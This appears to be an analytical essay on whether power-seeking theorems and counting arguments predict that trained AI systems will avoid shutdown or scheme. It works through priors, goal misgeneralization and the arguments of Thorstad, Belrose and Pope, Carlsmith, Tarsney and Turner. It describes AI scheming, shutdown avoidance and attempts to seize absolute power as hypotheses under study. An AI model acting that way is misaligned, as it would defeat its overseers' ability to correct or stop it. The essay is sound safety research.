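The author's reply is correct, because "almost none" needs a measure over descriptions. In the off/on environment, recording O's reward by its k-th power and leaving the other rewards unchanged gave "off" a probability of k/(k + 3). If we draw k uniformly between 0 and 1,000, 97 percent of the descriptions give "off" a probability above 0.9. If we instead use the j-th root and draw j uniformly from the same range, 99.7 percent of the descriptions give "off" a probability below 0.1. Shackel rejected meta-indifference for the same reason.

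Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi nevertheless attempt a count of this kind in *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox*. They average over every way of tossing a stick onto the circle, treating all the ways as equally possible. But they first have to choose what is tossed, and they expect a different answer for two pebbles marking the ends of the chord. Such an average also depends on the choice of coordinates. If we divide the range of a quantity into many cells and treat all the ways of sharing out probability among them alike, every cell gets the same probability on average, so the result is uniform in whichever coordinate we used to make the cells equal.

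The commenter had better arguments than the one about almost every space. If ignorance justified a probability of 1/2 for friendly goals, it would also justify 1/2 for any other specific goal, such as spending all one's time making anime characters. As with Keynes's book cover, these probabilities can't all be right. Of 1,000 mutually exclusive goals, at most 100 can have a probability of 1/100 or more, whatever the prior. So anyone who thinks a particular narrow goal is likely needs a reason. Developers' efforts to produce friendly goals are such a reason, but we can't judge how good it is from the arithmetic.

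The commenter also proposed specific sample spaces, such as setting the weights of an enormous neural network at random and looking only at the networks that are superintelligent. The commenter expected a vanishingly small fraction of these to be friendly. Bertrand's paradox does not undermine this claim, because the commenter specified the measure, and the author called it a more reasonable prior to start with. The remaining question is whether the process that produces real systems resembles a random draw. The author compared this with biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. The commenter agreed that almost all the work is in figuring out how training changes the distribution.

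### Reporting a range

The author preferred not to assign a probability when we know so little about the process that generates goals. In reply, the commenter described a bet in which you receive a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone and pay one cent if it does. Refusing would be absurd, and the commenter thought that accepting implies a probability distribution. But accepting shows only that you think the probability of survival is above about 1 in 100 billion. You could consistently accept this bet and refuse an even-money bet on either outcome.

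We can represent this attitude with a set of priors and report the lowest and highest probabilities they give. We can then say that most reward functions favour "on" if the probability of "off" is below 1/2 under every prior in the set. The table gives the ranges for the off/on environment under average reward, leaving out ties.

| Set of priors | Probability that "off" is best |
|---|---|
| All exchangeable distributions | 0.25 |
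| Mixtures of 90 percent exchangeable and 10 percent anything else | 0.225 to 0.325 |
| Densities between half and twice the uniform density on the cube | 0.125 to 0.5 |
| Normal rewards with a shared "alive" term of mean zero and any spread | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| All distributions that stay the same if every reward changes sign | 0 to 0.5 |
| Simplicity priors for which swapping two final states costs at most 2 bits | 0.08 to 0.57 |
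| Simplicity priors for which it costs at most 15 bits | 0.00001 to 0.9999 |
| Normal rewards with a shared "alive" term of any mean | 0 to 1 |
| All smooth priors with a positive density | 0 to 1 |

The mixtures are useful for someone who is fairly but not completely confident in exchangeability. They also limit what we can learn from the number of final states. With 1,000 final states after "on" instead of three, the range is from 0.0009 to 0.101. Adding more states can't bring the upper end below 0.1, because the other 10 percent of the prior might favour "off" however many states there are.

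Sign symmetry gives an upper limit of 1/2, as it did for the robot in the orchard. The sign-symmetric priors include every prior that makes the rewards independent and normal with mean zero in some linear coordinates, so they cover the earlier answers of 1/4, 1/8 and 5/16. The limit supports at least a weak preference for "on" without requiring us to choose among those coordinates, but we still need to believe that every goal is as likely as its opposite. If the shared "alive" term can have any mean, the symmetry fails and the range is again 0 to 1.

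The principle of indifference doesn't always narrow the set of priors enough to be useful. In Bertrand's chord problem, it requires only that the distribution stay the same when we rotate the circle. Bertrand's three answers range from 1/4 to 1/2, but Swanson proves that every probability from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle.

A set of priors can also be too large for us to learn from evidence. If we allow every smooth prior with a positive density and then find out that B's reward is higher than A's, the probability of "off" still ranges from 0 to 1 across the updated priors. The same happens with any evidence of positive probability that leaves both "off" and "on" possible. So to learn about an agent's goals from how engineers train it, we have to rule out some priors in advance.

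## From a fraction of reward functions to a prediction about a trained system

Suppose we have settled on a prior under which most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. To predict what a particular AI system will do, we need a longer argument:

1. Most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.
2. The reward function that the system ends up pursuing resembles a random draw from the same population.
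3. The system acts almost optimally for that reward function.
4. So the system will probably avoid shutdown.

The theorems are mainly about the first step, and a very high fraction there doesn't reduce doubts about the other two. Suppose 99 percent of reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, but there is a 10 percent chance that the system's goal doesn't resemble a random draw and a 20 percent chance that the system isn't close to optimal. The probability that the system avoids shutdown is then only guaranteed to be at least 1 − 0.01 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.69. Adding final states until the fraction of reward functions reaches 99.9999 percent raises this lower bound only to about 0.70.

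The reward function in the second step could be the one developers write for training or the goal the system learns, and these can differ. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers put it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

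### Could the agent's values easily have been different?

Thorstad attacks the second step, using the environment with two rooms and a shutdown state. This environment has eight states: shutdown, the starting state, three states in the left room and three in the right. An agent whose rewards for these states are (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1), in that order, shuts itself down. There are 1,680 different ways to arrange these rewards. Under average reward, shutdown is the unique best choice in only 321 of them, or 19 percent.

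Thorstad calls such facts motivationally inert, because the agent maximises its actual rewards, not a rearrangement of them. The other arrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, in which case we were lucky to get an agent that prefers shutdown. The theorem gives no reason to think the agent could easily have ended up with different rewards, since its model includes neither training nor the learning of values.

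Thorstad draws a comparison with a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two values would turn the person into a robber. It doesn't follow that someone with different parents and a different upbringing could easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options, at −150 and −500, gives 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, and 18 of them favour a crime. But adding crimes to the list doesn't make the person more likely to become a criminal.

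An earlier version of the objection concerns designers. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) points out that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. If we assume nothing about designers, we learn at most that they should use some judgment.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They warn that even designers who aim for a good reward function may find it hard to pick members of an orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that this difficulty needs a separate argument.

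A small calculation shows what the argument would have to establish. Suppose designers want the agent in the off/on environment to shut down, so they intend to give O a reward of 1 and every other final state a reward of 0. Each actual reward differs from the intended one by a normally distributed error with mean zero. The table gives the probability that "off" is still best under average reward.

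| Errors | 3 final states after "on" | 1,000 final states after "on" |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, standard deviation 0.2 | over 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Independent, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Standard deviation 0.5, same error for every state after "on" | 0.92 | 0.92 |

If the errors are large and independent, the warning from Turner and colleagues is justified. With 1,000 alternatives, at least one is likely to get a high reward by accident, and an optimal agent will find it. If the errors are small, or if one mistake affects all the alternatives alike, the number of alternatives hardly matters. The example of the old lady belongs in the last row, because someone who cares about not hurting her has the same reason to avoid robbery, blackmail and murder. Adding crimes to the list therefore doesn't add independent chances of going wrong.

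Thorstad expects mistakes about goals to become rarer as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. Many of the examples come from very simple agents, such as one that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to use them to open chests. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When Thorstad asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could recognise an obvious harm, but weaker evidence about what a system would do while pursuing a goal over a long period, because refusing in conversation is a different behaviour.

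### Overfitting as a parallel

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reject the second step for a different reason. They criticize an argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals in order to gain power later. According to this argument, which the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had discussed in a report, an AI with almost any long-term goal might behave well in training if it expected this to help it later, whereas an AI that is not scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well. There would therefore be "more" schemers than non-schemers among the systems that get high reward, so we should expect training to produce a schemer.

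Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to overfitting, which is what happens when a neural network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, and the network saw only 992 problems. The number of functions that get all of these right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

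Such networks learn to add, although the counting argument implies that they should fail almost completely on new problems. A function chosen uniformly from this set would get about one in 19,999 of the remaining problems right.

Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to behave this way. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data and scored below 53 percent on new data, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5 percent. The bad networks often had parameters close to those of the good ones, but ordinary training did not produce them.

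Belrose and Pope conclude from this and other arguments that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. They reject the principle of indifference altogether, but also consider a restricted version from the philosopher Michael Huemer. If one quantity explains another, Huemer applies indifference only to the first. This version would support the argument for scheming if an AI had something like a slot for its goal, separate from the machinery that pursues it, because the content of the slot would then explain the behaviour.

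Belrose and Pope doubt that training will produce such a slot. Keeping a system ready to pursue any goal takes a lot of resources, and a network can do better by specialising in the tasks it faces. They think networks learn many habits for different situations, which people may summarise as a goal. On this view the behaviour comes before the goal, so there is no special reason to think a uniform distribution over goals is the right one.

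### Carlsmith's restaurants

Carlsmith replied that he finds a looser argument more persuasive. If many kinds of goal could lead to scheming and we don't know which goals training favours, we should take scheming seriously. He compared this to guessing where Bob ate on Saturday, in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it would be strange to be confident that he avoided the Chinese restaurants.

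Suppose we then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Carlsmith doubted that this should change our guess about the restaurant much. Similarly, he thought the failure of a counting argument about overfitting need not make scheming very unlikely.

Carlsmith also questioned whether scheming resembles overfitting. A network that overfits does one thing on the training data and something unrelated elsewhere, whereas a schemer pursues the same goal in both places and only its circumstances change. So even if training favours systems that behave consistently, a schemer may count as consistent. Carlsmith would give the counting argument much less attention if we had good evidence about what training favours.

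The restaurant example has the same problem as Keynes's book cover. Treating every restaurant alike gives a probability of 1,000/1,101, or 0.91, that Bob ate Chinese food, while treating every cuisine alike gives 1/3. Carlsmith's conclusion holds either way, because he needs only a substantial probability. But a probability that can be 1/3 or 0.91 doesn't support the claim that training will produce a schemer most of the time. If that claim rests on a uniform distribution over functions, the overfitting example is strong evidence against it. The example is much weaker evidence for a probability of 0.1 percent. To support that figure, Belrose and Pope need positive evidence about what training favours.

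### Counting functions and counting programs

We can reject equal weights as unjustified without rejecting counting itself. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, argued that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Many different programs compute the same function, and simple functions have more such programs, because one can add comments and other unused code to a short program.

A commenter illustrated this with a network that has one megabyte of memory, or about 8 million bits. Suppose a table of the training answers takes up half of the memory. The other half can contain anything, so about 2^4,000,000 networks contain the table. If a program for addition takes 8,000 bits, it leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so 2^7,992,000 networks contain the program. Counting memory contents therefore predicts that the network will learn to add, while counting functions predicts that it won't.

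This count has much the same effect as a simplicity prior. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one commenter asked what counting still adds once simpler goals get more weight. Another replied that we multiply the number of possibilities by the weight of each. So the number matters, but we can't draw a conclusion from it without knowing the weights.

In a 2024 memo, Turner agreed with Belrose and Pope. Turner wrote that rescuing the argument would require estimating how much of the space of network parameters leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. Even that volume would only approximate the probabilities that matter for prediction. These are the probabilities that a network learns each behaviour when it is trained from random starting parameters on data in a random order. Researchers can estimate some of them by training many networks and recording what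 they do.

### Goals that are compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar include training in the theorem. They divide the states into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. A reward function is compatible with training if the actions the agent learned to take in the visited states are optimal under it. They assume that the agent learns one of these compatible reward functions, chosen uniformly at random.

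The trained agent next finds itself in an unfamiliar state, where one action shuts it down and the others don't. The shutdown state gives its reward only once. Some of the other states are recurrent, which means that the agent can return to them again and again. Let n be the number of recurrent states within reach for which the agent's discounted number of visits is greater than 1. This number grows as the discount rate γ approaches 1. The proof then has three steps:

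1. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be higher than that of each of the n states, since the agent would collect any of those rewards more often.
2. Swapping the reward for shutdown with that of any one of the n states makes shutdown suboptimal.
3. The swap involves only unfamiliar states, so the new reward function is still compatible with training.

By the retargetability theorem, the agent then avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, leaving out ties.

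Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set. They also assume finitely many states and actions, no negative rewards, and a high discount rate. Finally, they assume that the agent can't get back from the unfamiliar state to any state it visited in training.

The third step of the proof also requires that the agent had no way to reach the unfamiliar states during training, a condition that is not on their list. Otherwise, the rewards in those states can affect which behavior was optimal in training. Suppose that at γ = 0.99 the agent learned to stay in a familiar state with reward 1, which is worth 100 in total. It could have left for the unfamiliar state, where shutdown gives a single reward of 10 and a recurrent state A gives 0, so staying was optimal. If we swap those two rewards, leaving for A is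 worth about 980, so staying is no longer optimal and the swapped reward function is not compatible with training. CoinRun avoids this problem because an agent in a level with the coin at the end can't walk into a level with the coin elsewhere.

The assumption about negative rewards strongly affects the answer. Suppose the agent can shut down or go straight to A, B or C and stay there, and γ = 0.9. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is best with probability 0.1³/4, or one in 4,000, because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, while the others accumulate. If rewards are uniform between −1 and 1, the probability rises to about 1/8. If the four rewards are −1, −2, −3 and −4 in any order, shutdown is best in all 24 arrangements, because its total reward is at least −4, while the discounted total for staying on is at most −10. Rewards like these are realistic, because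 engineers often give an agent a small penalty for every step so that it finishes quickly.

The random choice of goal is the most important assumption. The agent can reach only unfamiliar states, and training does not restrict the rewards of those states, so the guaranteed fraction is the same as it would be without training. In the model, training therefore cannot affect the choice about shutdown.

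Real goals probably carry over from familiar states to unfamiliar ones. In the earlier example with individual reward terms and a shared "alive" term of standard deviation 10, "off" was best with probability 0.467. Suppose the agent first trained in another off/on environment with the same shared term but different individual terms. The probability that "off" is best in the new environment is then 0.94 if "off" was best in training and 0.05 if "on" was. With IID rewards, it is 1/4 in both cases.

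In CoinRun, a goal carried over from training to new levels. Krakovna and Kramar describe two types of compatible goal, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. But if every unfamiliar screen has its own independent reward, almost all compatible reward functions are of neither type, and the agent should have done something arbitrary when the coin moved. Instead it ran to the end of the level. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that randomizing the coin's position in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix the problem. Under the uniform model, those episodes should have made no difference in levels the agent had never seen.

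Krakovna and Kramar's result therefore shows that good behaviour in training is logically compatible with avoiding shutdown later, and that there can be many goals that lead to both. It doesn't give the probability that training will produce one of these goals.

### Random desires and the reach of power

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that if an agent's desires are random, instrumental rationality favours some kinds of choice, but fewer than Bostrom suggested. According to Thorstad, these are preserving options, preserving one's current goals, and leaving less of the future up to chance.

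Gallow doesn't think this leads to seeking power over people. Disempowering humanity could remove options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. And an agent may prefer to keep an option open without wanting to make it as secure as possible. It might decline an offer to switch off, for instance, without going so far as to disable every machine that might one day switch it off.

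Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes. An agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can bring about every lottery available in the other and at least one more. Tarsney proves that if an agent's utility function is drawn at random from any distribution that meets certain conditions, the agent is more likely than not to choose the situation in which it has more power. Survival often gives an agent more power than death, because a living agent can usually do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened if it had died.

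Real choices are rarely this simple, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will prefer. Suppose there are two situations, each with the same ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out an outcome of its choice and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4 and leave the other nine with 1/12 each.

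| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that dislikes only one of the ten outcomes wants protection from it, while an agent that likes only one wants a better chance of getting it. Both kinds of agent are consistent with treating all ten outcomes alike, so we have to know how common each kind is. The orbits of the absorbing state and the forced cycle led to different answers for the same reason.

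Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. If an agent can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, few other situations would serve its goals better, whatever those goals are. The thesis is therefore more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it could take control of everything than if it is one among many rivals in a world like ours.

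But the agent also has to think the attempt is worth the risk. Suppose its best outcome is worth 1, its worst is worth 0, and leaving things as they are is worth u. It has a 10 percent chance of gaining absolute power, which would bring its best outcome, and failure brings its worst. The attempt has an expected value of 0.1, so the agent tries only if u is below 0.1. If u is uniform between 0 and 1, 10 percent of agents try. If u² is uniform, 1 percent do, and if √u is uniform, 32 percent do. The choice of scale therefore matters again once success is uncertain. Tarsney leaves such calculations to future work because they need a well-motivated distribution over utility functions.

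Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the idea that agents tend to seek power, but that it may be of limited use for prediction. The paper does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

### Reward as a training signal

Even if we knew the reward function, we would still need the third step. The 2021 theorems assume an agent that acts optimally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman agents rarely do so in complex environments. Turner was able to extend the results to nearly optimal agents, but thought that these agents might have to be extremely close to optimal.

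Suppose the rewards of O, A, B and C are uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent accepts any final state within 0.1 of the best. "Off" is then acceptable with probability 0.35 instead of 0.25. With 999 final states after "on", the probability is 0.101 instead of 0.001. How often the agent shuts down depends on how it chooses among acceptable options. If it picks one at random, it still shuts down in only one case in 1,000. If it has learned to comply with a request to shut down whenever "off" is acceptable, it shuts down in about one case in ten, and adding more final states can't bring this below 10 percent.

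In May 2023, Turner made a more basic criticism in a note on the write-up of the pixel-flipping example. Turner called the results correct in their narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. The write-up had treated the reward function as the agent's goal, when it mainly determines how training changes the agent.

The simplest learning rule of this kind, REINFORCE, shows what Turner meant. After the agent takes action a in state s and receives reward R, the rule changes the network's parameters by

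α · R · ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes that action and α sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward controls how far the parameters move in that direction. The agent need not know what the reward was, or want more of it.

A reward also has no effect if the agent never does anything to receive it. Suppose an agent in the off/on environment begins training with a 99 percent chance of choosing "off", and all rewards are positive. Each reward for "off" makes the agent more likely to choose it again, so the chance that it never tries "on" in 100 episodes is at least 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. It may keep choosing "off" even if "on" would have given it 1,000 times as much reward.

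Turner and Tadepalli had already dropped the assumption of optimality and asked only whether permuting rewards can redirect training. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, an agent rewarded 1 for the starting screen and 0 for all others learns to stay put. If the reward is moved to the final screen, a good enough training method will produce an agent that wins. In his note, Turner credited this later work with a more realistic treatment of reward.

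Turner and Tadepalli argue that developers want training methods they can redirect in this way, because such methods are useful for many tasks. They speculate that once the methods are good enough, agents trained for real-world tasks will tend to seek power. In their view, the reinforcement learning agents of 2022 were harmless in this respect because they could not learn such complicated plans.

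This is a better answer to the third step than to the second. A car with responsive steering can go into a ditch more easily than one that only goes straight, but we need to know about the driver to predict where it will go. A training method that can produce many different agents likewise gives its developers more influence over the result. In the 2024 memo, Turner listed both papers among "irrelevant counting arguments" and regretted spending thousands of hours on the theorems.

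Turner still worried about people who deliberately build AI agents and instruct them to carry out large projects. Such an agent might pursue its instructions by comparing plans, so the idea that survival and resources are useful could apply to it quite directly. But we would then work out what is useful to the agent from its instructions and environment, without needing a distribution over all reward functions.

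### What experiments can measure

Some experiments have tested systems with random goals. A commenter on Turner's write-up described one in which researchers gave a chess program a random score for each position instead of a sensible evaluation. When versions of the program played each other, the ones that searched further ahead won consistently. They tended to choose moves that left them with more legal moves later. If one move leads to 30 positions and another to 10, all with independent random scores, the highest score is among the 30 with probability 3/4.

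This supports the first and third steps together, because searching for the highest random score did lead the program to keep its options open. But the researchers built in the randomness, and the program didn't learn its scores through training.

Researchers at the company Gladstone AI ran a similar calculation for an agent that moves around a grid. They drew each cell's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, calculated the optimal behaviour for each set of rewards, and averaged the results to find the agent's POWER in each cell. In a maze, POWER was highest wherever several corridors met when the discount rate was 0.01, and in a few cells near the centre when it was 0.99. These calculations illustrate how POWER works in larger environments. They can't be used to determine whether trained agents seek POWER, because the researchers assumed optimal behaviour and chose the reward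 distribution themselves.

The addition network and CoinRun both involve real training, and both give evidence against a uniform distribution over everything that fits the training data. But neither has a shutdown option, so they don't test the claim that most goals favour avoiding shutdown.

To test the third step directly, experimenters would draw many reward functions from a stated distribution, train a separate agent on each, and count how many avoid shutdown. In the off/on environment with IID rewards and very patient agents, the predicted share is 75 percent. With 100 agents, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 75 percent from 50. A positive result would show that training can find the behaviour the theorems describe. It would not support the second step, because the experimenters would have chosen the distribution.

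To test the second step, researchers would have to use the rewards and training data that developers actually use, repeat the training with different random starting points, and measure how often the agents avoid shutdown in new situations. They would also have to vary the rewards to include mistakes that developers might plausibly make. One agent that resists shutdown would show that such behaviour is possible, but researchers would need repeated training runs to estimate how common it is, and the estimate would apply only to that kind of training.
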